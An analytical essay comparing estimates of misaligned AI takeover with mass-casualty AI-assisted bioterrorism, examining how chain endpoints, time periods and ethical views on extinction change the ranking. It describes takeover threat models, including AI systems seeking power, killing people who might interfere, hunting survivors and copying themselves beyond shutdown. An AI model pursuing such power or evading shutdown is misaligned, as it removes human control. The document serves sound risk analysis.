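# Comparing AI takeover with mass-casualty AI misuse when the two end in different outcomes

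## The two chains and where each one ends

People who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have two main worries. One is that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions and take control of the world. The other is that people will use AI to do enormous harm, such as by making and releasing a dangerous virus. Governments, companies and donors have limited money and attention, so they want to know which risk is larger. Writers often answer by comparing the probabilities of the two.

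Estimates of the probability of AI takeover and of mass-casualty misuse usually refer to different outcomes. A takeover estimate typically gives the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future. A misuse estimate typically gives the chance that a great many people die while nearly everyone else survives. Because these outcomes differ in severity, a higher probability of misuse would not by itself show that misuse is the greater danger.

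### Chains, links and endpoints

Each probability is for a chain of events that leads to a harmful outcome, with each event needed for the next. Each event is a link in the chain, and its conditional probability is the chance that it happens given that all the earlier events have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain.

Take a chain of three links, with invented figures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody sets out in a given year to make a dangerous virus. Suppose that such a person has a 10% chance of succeeding, and that a finished virus has a 50% chance of starting an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Then the chance of such an epidemic in that year is

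0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%.

The 50% applies only if somebody has tried and succeeded, so doubting that anybody will try is a reason to lower the 20% but not the 50%.

A chain's endpoint is the outcome at which an analyst stops adding links and calculates the chain's probability. The analyst doesn't have to stop at 100,000 deaths. If they add a fourth link, that the epidemic goes on to kill a tenth of humanity, and give it a probability of 2%, the chain's probability falls from 1% to 0.02%, even though nothing about the world has changed. An extra link can never raise the chain's probability, because no link has a probability greater than 1. Ending one chain earlier than the other therefore makes it look more likely for reasons that have nothing to do with how dangerous it is. A matched comparison avoids this by using the same endpoint and period for both chains.

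Published estimates have the same structure with more links. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by lone individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. It multiplies the number of people with the relevant training by the shares who could make a virus, would get past the remaining obstacles, and would try in a given year, and then by the chance that an attack would cause an epidemic. The estimated risk of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year without AI help. It rises to about 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%, if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and attack planning.

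Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a takeover chain of six premises, each conditional on the ones before. The first is that it will become feasible to build powerful AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic position. The fifth is that such systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe. Righetti's chain does not require an outcome that severe, because it ends once an epidemic has taken off.

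### The scale of outcomes

Misaligned takeover means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over the world. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm or to seize power, which excludes accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* likewise separates intentional misuse from laboratory errors and other inadvertent harm. Both terms describe how a disaster comes about, and the literature has separate terms for how bad it is.

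A mass-casualty event kills very many people but leaves most of humanity alive. This range is so wide that the term means little without a threshold. A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale. The organisers of the main forecasting tournament on these questions, held in 2022, defined it as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction is the death of all humans, though the organisers also counted any fall in the population to below 5,000.

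With a world population of about 8 billion, the thresholds look like this:

| Outcome | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| A common threshold for a mass-casualty epidemic | 100,000 | about 0.001% |
| Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off | 2.5 million | about 0.03% |
| Global catastrophe | 800 million | 10% |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 100% |

The 1918 influenza illustrates the gap between the rows. It killed 1% to 5% of the people then alive, according to *Extinction of the human species*, which would be 80 to 400 million people today. An epidemic on that scale would be at least 800 times the 100,000 threshold but still fall short of a global catastrophe. Righetti's upper estimate for a lone attacker's epidemic, 10 million deaths, is one-eightieth of the catastrophe threshold.

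Permanent disempowerment, which has no row in the table, means that humanity loses control over its future and never regains it, whether or not people survive. A takeover could kill all eight billion people or none. In Carlsmith's discussion, the AI systems might use biological or nuclear weapons against people who resist them, or they might gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. Carlsmith compares the result to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world goes although no single human rules it. Forecasters therefore have to ask about disempowerment separately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates on such questions, does this in its 2026 project *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, with one question about AI killing a tenth of humanity and another about human disempowerment.

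The broadest term is existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies, as would a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never rebuilt. Permanent disempowerment also qualifies on most accounts, but not by definition, so Carlsmith makes this step a separate premise. Someone who expected AI systems pursuing their own values to create a good future could accept that humans will lose control but deny that the result is an existential catastrophe.

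### The comparison with real figures

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) provides a convenient figure for the misuse chain. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates and 27 with expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. It also surveyed 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Each person estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen different assumptions about what large language models would be able to do.

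The median expert estimate began at 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Other assumptions had effects of similar size. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed stronger protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'.

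Both groups were wrong about the timing. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME, and most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the virologists.

A later survey by the same institute makes it doubtful that 1.5% has remained the experts' real estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists who answered after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, on a looser question that counted laboratory leaks as human-caused and accepted $1 trillion in damage in place of the deaths. The panel then learned the result of a trial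 in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. After seeing this result, the panel lowered its median forecast to 0.2%.

The superforecasters did stand apart in predicting the trial itself. Their median guess for the group with language models was 16%, which was too high but much closer than the virologists' 40%. The models in the trial date from the summer of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about their successors. Different evidence would also have moved the panel a long way, since its median forecast was 1.3% if half of the novices in a repeat of the trial succeeded. Success in the laboratory seems to move these forecasters more than scores on a written test. Still,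 somebody arguing that misuse risk is large would cite the 1.5% figure, and it shows what goes wrong.

For the takeover chain, take Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% by 2070. Read the two numbers as they stand, 5% against 1.5%, and takeover looks more than three times as likely as misuse. But 1.5% is the risk in a single year and 5% is the risk over decades. To put them on the same period, suppose that the yearly risk stays at 1.5% from 2026 through 2070, which is 45 years. The chance of getting through one year without such an epidemic is 0.985, and the chance of getting through all 45 is 0.985 multiplied by itself 45 times:

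1 − 0.985⁴⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.51 = 0.49.

The cumulative risk is about one half, which makes misuse look ten times as likely as takeover. This reverses the ranking, even though the calculation uses no facts about viruses or AI.

The calculation assumes a constant annual rate, which the experts never endorsed, since their forecast was for 2028. The risk in 2050 might be far higher because AI has given more people more skill, or far lower because screening and vaccines have improved. Over the same 45 years, the baseline of 0.3% a year gives about 13%, and the 0.4% that the experts expected with safeguards in place gives about 17%. AI doesn't account for all of the 1.5% either, because that figure includes the 0.3% baseline, which the experts estimated before supposing any new AI ability.

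Forecasts that cover several periods show how badly a constant rate can mislead. In its 2026 project, the Forecasting Research Institute has four leading AI models estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. In September 2026 the median was 0.01% for the next twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Holding the twelve-month figure constant would give about 0.24% by 2050, which is 1/25 of the median forecast. The yearly rate implied by these forecasts rises to roughly 0.3% in the 2030s and 2040s, then falls by about half. The forecasts are open to doubt, but anyone who extends a one-year estimate over half a century is also making a long-range forecast, usually without noticing.

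Even if the constant rate is right and the periods match, the ten-to-one ratio still compares an epidemic that may kill 0.001% of humanity with the loss of the whole future to AI. The second outcome affects 80,000 times as many people, if we count everyone who would live or die under AI rule. This mismatch of outcomes is independent of the mismatch of periods. Correcting it requires adding new links to the chain, with evidence for each, whereas converting between periods requires only an assumption about rates.

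A 2008 survey gives some idea of how much the endpoint matters when cause and period stay fixed. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk estimated the chances of various disasters before 2100. They put the risk of an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people at 10% and the risk of one causing human extinction at 2%. For natural pandemics, the figures were 5% and 0.05%. The survey was informal and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, so the levels deserve little weight. The ratios are more interesting. Moving the endpoint from a billion deaths to extinction cut the estimate by a factor of five for engineered pandemics and a hundred for natural ones, and a billion deaths is already 10,000 times the threshold in the 2025 study.

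The misuse chain starts with a 49% chance of at least one epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 2070, while the takeover chain ends with a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. Misuse is the likelier route to existential catastrophe if more than about one in ten of the futures with such an epidemic go on, because of it, to extinction or some other permanent loss. Carlsmith raised the takeover estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, which raises that threshold to at least one in five. The 46 experts' answers can't settle whether the true share exceeds either threshold, because they were asked only about the chance of an epidemic passing 100,000 deaths.

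## The view that both chains should run to extinction or permanent disempowerment

One way to match the two chains is to add links to the misuse chain until it ends where Carlsmith's takeover chain already does, with humanity extinct or permanently disempowered. People who favour this endpoint accept that an epidemic that killed 800 million people would be horrific, but they think that humanity could recover from it and that the worst outcomes are the ones that rule out recovery.

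### The case for counting permanent loss

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the surviving 1% rebuild, almost all of human history is still to come.

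The view doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Parfit expected two groups with little else in common to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to all the happiness that future people would have had. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would mourn the science, the art and the progress towards a just world that later centuries would have brought.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, quantifies the utilitarian version. The supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and every second of delay in settling it would forgo more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling the supercluster sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose a tiny fraction of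 the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of permanent loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least that long. This comparison would hold even if the guess about lives per star were badly wrong, since the error would affect both sides equally.

Permanent disempowerment is included for the same reason. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the example of an AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as we conserve giant pandas.

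Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, not to humanity. Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that an AI that replaced us would itself be life of that kind. Whether its takeover was an existential catastrophe would then depend on what it did with the future, which is the doubt behind Carlsmith's sixth premise. Ending both chains at humanity's extinction or loss of control removes the ambiguity, but also includes a few futures that some people who hold this view would not regret.

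Surveys can easily use this endpoint. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers to a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covered AI advances in general, which would include misuse, and another covered only humans' inability to control advanced AI.

### Whether people who never exist can lose anything

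The main ethical objection is that nobody would be there to suffer the loss. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* phrases this as "a cost to whom?" On this view, people who never come into existence are not deprived of anything, and a loss that falls on no one should carry little or no weight.

Torres uses the term "equivalence views" for theories on which extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On these views, a catastrophe that kills more and more people gets worse with each death until the last person dies, and then gets no worse. Parfit thinks it becomes much worse when humanity dies out. The philosopher Jan Narveson holds an equivalence view, and thinks nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity died out. Torres also holds one, with some qualifications, and still regards an AI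 killing more than eight billion people as about the worst thing that could happen. But equivalence views put extinction closer to smaller disasters than Parfit does. On an equivalence view, Parfit's two wars would differ only by the deaths of 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people today, and an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be about a tenth as bad as extinction.

A rough calculation shows how much turns on the weight of possible people. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts another ten million years at a steady population, with lives of 100 years. Compare extinction with an epidemic that kills 800 million people and leaves the rest to recover fully:

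| Weight of each possible person, relative to a living one | How many times worse extinction is |
|---|---|
| Equal | about 625,000 |
| One thousandth | about 635 |
| None | 10 |

The loss of possible people outweighs the deaths of everyone alive unless each possible person counts for about 1/60,000 as much as a living one, or less. To defeat the view, an objector therefore has to give possible people almost no weight or none, rather than just less weight than living people.

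Some objectors do say that, and the standard reply comes from another part of Parfit's book. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so within a few generations they change who exists. Suppose a country chooses a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later. The victims would never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living until the catastrophe struck, the choice was worse for none of them, yet it seems plainly wrong. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem, and it suggests that a morality concerned only with harm to particular people is incomplete.

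The reply doesn't fully support Parfit's conclusion about the two wars. The victims of the energy policy exist, but after extinction nobody would. Someone could hold that we owe a decent world to whoever will live in it but have no duty to ensure that anyone will. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* cites British radiation guidelines under which people living at any time in the future deserve at least as much protection as people alive now, but those guidelines don't address whether we must ensure that there are future people. Parfit also did not find the principle that he thought would explain why the risky policy is wrong. The obvious candidate, maximising total happiness, implies that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of people who flourish, a conclusion Parfit found repugnant.

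Another reply does not depend on possible people. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. If so, people alive today have a stake in whether music, friendship and science continue after their deaths. This gives them a reason to treat extinction as worse than the deaths it involves, though probably not hundreds of thousands of times worse.

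Bostrom meets the objection on its own terms as well. If only living people count, sudden extinction costs each of them about 40 years, which makes preventing it "very important but not completely dominating", in the same range as world poverty and disease. Bostrom then adds that some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy an immensely better future. Even a 1% chance of that could make extinction an enormous loss to them. But this reasoning gives the living a motive for haste too, since most of them will otherwise die of old age. In a simple model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), successful superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, while failure kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

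(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. With a gain of only 20 years, the limit drops to one third. The model deliberately leaves future generations out. Anyone who leaves them out in order to play down extinction should notice how large a gamble the same ethics can recommend.

MacAskill and Assadi raise a different objection. They accept that the long-term future matters enormously but doubt that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. They think institutions, values and distributions of power could become permanent this century in ways that make the future much worse but fall well short of existential catastrophe. If they are right, a probability of extinction or disempowerment omits some of what supporters of that endpoint care about. That would be a reason to examine more kinds of permanent loss, but not to return to an endpoint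 of 100,000 deaths.

### Adding the missing links to the misuse chain

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, supply a formula for the missing links. For any given risk over a stated period, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe, once it happens, becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to end humanity. They use "global catastrophe" to mean one severe enough to threaten the future of civilisation. They set no number of deaths, so the forecasting tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity is a convenient stand-in.

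Each factor measures how often a particular defence fails. Prevention keeps c down. Against an engineered virus, it includes screening synthetic DNA orders and catching would-be attackers. Response keeps g down, for example by detecting an outbreak early and slowing its spread while case numbers are still small. Resilience, which keeps e down, is whatever lets some people survive and eventually rebuild. For example, people live all over the planet, and some go months without outside contact or own several years' worth of food.

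Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 10%, g is 10% and e is 3%. Then

p = 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.0003, or 0.03%.

A reader who stopped at c would put the risk at 10%, more than 300 times too high. Stopping after g would give 1%, still more than 30 times too high.

The invented figures can also fill in the links missing from the earlier comparison. In that comparison, misuse matched takeover only if about one in ten of the futures with an epidemic of more than 100,000 deaths ended in permanent loss. With these figures, g × e is 0.3%, or about one in 330. The misuse chain would fall from 49% to roughly 0.15%, and takeover, at Carlsmith's original 5%, would be over 30 times as likely. This reverses the ranking again, and it would flip back if g and e were both about six times as large. Nobody has measured either factor, and e covers both the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone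 directly and the chance that the survivors never recover.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues designed e for extinction alone. To match the endpoint here, e must also include any permanent loss of control that follows the catastrophe, such as a lasting dictatorship that takes power in the chaos, and this can only raise its value.

The formula also affects which measures should get funding. Halving any one of the three factors halves p, so somebody who cares about this endpoint should value a measure that halves e, perhaps by helping survivors feed themselves, as highly as one that halves c. Somebody who ends the chain at c would see no value in halving e.

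### Why the added links may weigh less on takeover

Adding a link to a chain barely lowers the chain's probability if the link is nearly certain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks into classes, one for each defence that a risk has to get through, which helps to show when a link is nearly certain.

Origin describes how prevention fails. A risk may be natural, or it may start with a few people who don't foresee the harm (unseen), foresee it without intending it (accident), or intend it (malicious). When the harm takes many people to cause, the corresponding classes are latent, commons and conflict. Scaling describes how the damage becomes global. It may be large from the start, grow in one or two huge steps through some point of leverage, or cascade through many smaller steps. Endgame describes how the risk causes human extinction. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could be,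 a vector risk travels with them, and in an agency risk somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Two other classes act indirectly. Habitat risks ruin the environment people need, and capability risks destroy an ability society needs to survive in the long run.

They apply the scheme to five examples:

| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
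| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The pandemic and AI cases differ in every column. The difference in origin matters least here, and "unseen" is a dated label for the AI case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose it because they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. AI developers now discuss the danger openly, so "accident" fits better.

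Scaling bears on g. An epidemic spreads from person to person, which usually gives health authorities several chances to slow it. Leverage leaves fewer chances to intervene, although blocking even one of its steps would help a great deal.

The two chains differ most in the last step, from global catastrophe to extinction or permanent disempowerment. A virus reaches people only if other people carry it to them, and it does not change its route to reach a submarine crew that has stayed at sea. An AI agent can work out where people would hide, watch for them and change its plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that this may make resilience easier to defeat. Suppose that a pandemic and a hostile AI both have a c of 10% and a g of 10%, so both chains come to 1% if they stop at global catastrophe. If e is 3% for the pandemic and 60% for the AI, the full chains come to 0.03% and 0.6%, which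 makes the AI 20 times as dangerous.

A high e does not make takeover likely. An AI that could overcome every human response would need extraordinary abilities, and c and g account for how unlikely people are to build such a system and fail to notice what it was doing. The argument from agency concerns only how much the last link lowers the probability, so someone who thinks takeover very unlikely can fully accept it.

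Human attackers can be agents too, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly allow. The word "vector" in the table describes one imagined attack, not misuse as a whole. A group that wanted everyone dead could release a virus and then search for survivors. Such attackers are rare. Torres finds that almost no one who thinks human extinction would be a good thing endorses murder as the means, though a few fringe groups have. An attacking group would also have to survive its own epidemic, keep fuel and communications going while the economy collapsed, and stay committed to the search for years.

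An AI might escape some of this trouble, but it needs electricity and working hardware, which people currently maintain. Unless it had robots to do that work, it would destroy itself by killing everyone. A human attacker might also have AI agents to search for survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that misuse may involve autonomous systems, so the two kinds of risk are not mutually exclusive. Any capable AI trying to reach survivors has the advantage in the final stage, whether it chose that goal or a person assigned it.

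The AI in the table kills people because they might interfere, so its motive for pursuing survivors would also weaken as their numbers fell. A few thousand people without industry could hardly interfere with anything. This lowers the chance of extinction but barely changes the chance of permanent disempowerment, because the AI would still be there to prevent the survivors from regaining control. Survivors of an epidemic would usually have no such opponent. If the endpoint can be either extinction or permanent disempowerment, the AI's continued presence is a better reason to give takeover a high e than its supposed ability to find every last survivor.

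Takeover can also reach the endpoint without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability of permanent loss into two parts:

P(loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(loss, given catastrophe) + P(loss without catastrophe).

The epidemic chain contributes only to extinction. Takeover can also contribute to permanent disempowerment, since people might gradually hand over authority to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take it back. Requiring every takeover to pass through c, g and e would leave out those cases.

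### When the three factors depend on one another

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that multiplying c, g and e doesn't require them to be independent. The conditional probabilities are still easy to get wrong. If an attack has overcome the world's response, its virus is probably more contagious or harder to treat than most, which also affects the chance of survival.

In an invented case, c is again 10%. Crude attacks cause nine in ten of the catastrophes, and each has a 5% chance of becoming global and no chance of ending humanity. Experts cause the rest, and their attacks have a 55% chance of becoming global and, if they do, a 30% chance of ending humanity. Across all attacks, g averages 10% and the chance of ending humanity once an attack is global averages 3%, as before. But experts are behind 55% of the attacks that become global, so the correct e is 0.55 × 30%, or 16.5%. The risk of extinction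 is then 0.165%, five and a half times what multiplying the averages gives.

The same effect can make a good policy look bad. If DNA screening stopped every crude attack and none of the expert ones, e would rise from 16.5% to 30%, even though the total risk of extinction would stay the same and far fewer people would die in smaller epidemics. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging a safeguard by the conditional probability alone.

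Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give examples of how the defences might affect one another, but did not model these effects. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. One global catastrophe might also leave humanity too weak to withstand a second that it would otherwise have survived. An epidemic started by terrorists could similarly make a later AI takeover easier, by distracting governments or pushing them to rely on AI systems they had not tested properly. That future belongs to both chains, so adding their probabilities would count it twice.

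## The view that both chains should stop at mass deaths

A second way to match the chains is to shorten the takeover chain so that both end when a large number of people have died, whether or not humanity later recovers. The misuse chain from the 2025 survey already ends at 100,000 deaths, but Carlsmith's takeover chain continues well past that point.

### The case for stopping early

Nearly every moral view treats the deaths of people now alive as a grave loss. Utilitarians count the happiness the victims would have had, and rights theorists count the wrong done to each victim. Someone who thinks extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves can agree with Parfit that an epidemic that kills a million people is a grave loss, even though they disagree about the worth of future generations. A government or charity whose members can't settle that dispute can still agree on mass deaths as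 the endpoint.

The endpoint also fits the way governments normally justify spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the far future. Righetti treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. If a catastrophe would kill half the people in a country of 340 million, a programme that cut its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save 170,000 lives on average. At Righetti's rate, that is worth about $1.4 trillion.

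Shorter chains also need less guesswork. Stopping at 100,000 deaths removes the unmeasured links between an epidemic and extinction from the misuse chain. It also removes the takeover steps that are furthest from anything people have seen, including the last step, which Carlsmith admits he has not thought about very much.

Carlsmith also points out that long chains may bias the estimate. People are often reluctant to call any single premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the final number, whatever the subject. Removing two premises should reduce this bias, but the probabilities assigned to the rest would still be guesses.

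### Harm thresholds in laws and company policies

Some governments already regulate AI with thresholds far below extinction. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, makes the largest AI developers publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the bill's definition, which is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

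The incident must also involve one of three kinds of model behavior. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is misuse. It might escape the control of its developer or user, which could be an early step in a takeover. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The same two numbers apply in all three cases, so the law uses a matched endpoint, although it doesn't assign probabilities to reaching it.

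New York has adopted the same definition in the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The original bill set a slightly higher bar of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It excludes falls in share value from property damage, so a stock-market crash would not count.

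OpenAI uses two thresholds. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new laws, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The higher threshold may not last. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was replacing much of the *Preparedness Framework*.

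| Where the threshold appears | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion of property damage |
| OpenAI's legal compliance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion of property damage |
| OpenAI's older framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| The 2025 survey on epidemics | More than 100,000 deaths | None |

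The survey's threshold is 2,000 times the one in the two laws. Legislators had good reason to set theirs so low, since these laws are meant to make companies publish their plans and report trouble early. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Legislators could vote for these laws without believing that 51 deaths are as bad as a million. The laws' thresholds are therefore good evidence that governments will act on harms far short of extinction, but weak evidence that two dangers should be ranked by the probability of crossing some line.

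### Cutting Carlsmith's chain short

Carlsmith gives the six premises these probabilities:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic position, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
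| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth premise is the step in the chain closest to a mass-casualty event. Carlsmith gives it 65% because some developers will probably be careless and others will feel pressure to keep up with them. He doesn't go higher because he hopes that smaller accidents would come first and prompt a response, and that companies would have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because there is "a very big difference" between a trillion dollars of damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity.

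Stopping after the fourth premise raises the takeover estimate from 5.1% to 13.5%. The epidemic risk of 1.5% a year came to about 49% by 2070, so misuse now looks less than four times as likely as takeover, down from ten times with the unmatched figures. That lead depends heavily on the forecast. The experts' baseline of 0.3% a year gives about 13%, roughly equal to the takeover estimate. A later panel chose 0.2% after seeing how little AI had helped novices in the laboratory, which gives just under 9% and makes takeover more likely than misuse. These lower figures also include epidemics in which AI plays no part.

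Carlsmith also raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but he did not give new figures for the separate premises. The effect on the shortened chain depends on which premises changed. Its probability is now above 26% if only the first four did, and still 13.5% if only the last two did.

The first premise has become easier to believe since 2021. Carlsmith lists hacking among the tasks that are a source of power. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says that the Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Raising the first premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 20.8% for the shortened chain and 7.9% for the full one. The ratio between them stays at 2.6 because it depends only on the last two premises.

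All of these numbers are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations seemed most vivid that day.

### Why a trillion dollars is a poor measure of deaths

The fourth premise's threshold is in dollars, while the survey's is in deaths. At Righetti's rate of about $8.3 million per death, $1 trillion corresponds to 120,000 deaths, which is close to the survey's 100,000. But this comparison holds only if all the damage consists of deaths, and it need not include any. Carlsmith's examples of escalating failures are AI systems that steal money, seize control of infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale, and theft could cause $1 trillion in damage without killing anyone.

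Deaths and economic costs were only loosely related in past disasters, and the same might be true of an AI disaster. Carlsmith cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. Chernobyl cost nearly five times as much as Katrina, but only a few dozen people died in the explosion and of acute radiation sickness, while Katrina killed more than a thousand. Estimates of later cancer deaths from Chernobyl vary enormously. Of the three, only Covid-19 would reach the fourth premise's trillion-dollar threshold, and it is also the only one that killed more than 100,000 people.

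The trillion dollars is also a total across all incidents up to 2070. A hundred separate thefts of $10 billion each would exceed the survey's threshold in money, at the rate above, without any event resembling an epidemic. A comparable figure would be the 13.5% multiplied by the chance that, given damage on this scale, a single event kills more than 100,000 people. Nobody seems to have estimated that chance, but if it were one half, the figure would fall to 6.8%.

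Stopping at mass deaths can also exclude some AI takeovers. AI systems that gained power mostly by selling useful goods and services might end up permanently in charge without ever killing anyone or causing a trillion dollars of damage. People who chose this endpoint because they care about deaths may accept that omission, but few of them would be indifferent to living under such a regime.

### Takeover attempts that fail

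The shorter chain doesn't require AI systems to take over. In Carlsmith's figures, 60% of the futures that reach the fourth premise never reach the fifth, and these make up about 8% of all futures. In them, AI systems do at least a trillion dollars of damage, but humanity keeps some or all of its power. People might shut the systems down and repair the harm. They might also be unable to get rid of the systems, or unwilling to do what that would take, and end up sharing power with them, which Carlsmith regards as a dire and possibly unstable position.

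Carlsmith notes that if an AI system had made too many copies of itself to hunt down, people might have to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer. Hospitals, food supplies and water systems all depend on computers, so even a successful defence of this kind could kill a great many people. If the takeover chain stops at mass deaths, these deaths belong in it, even though no AI system intended them.

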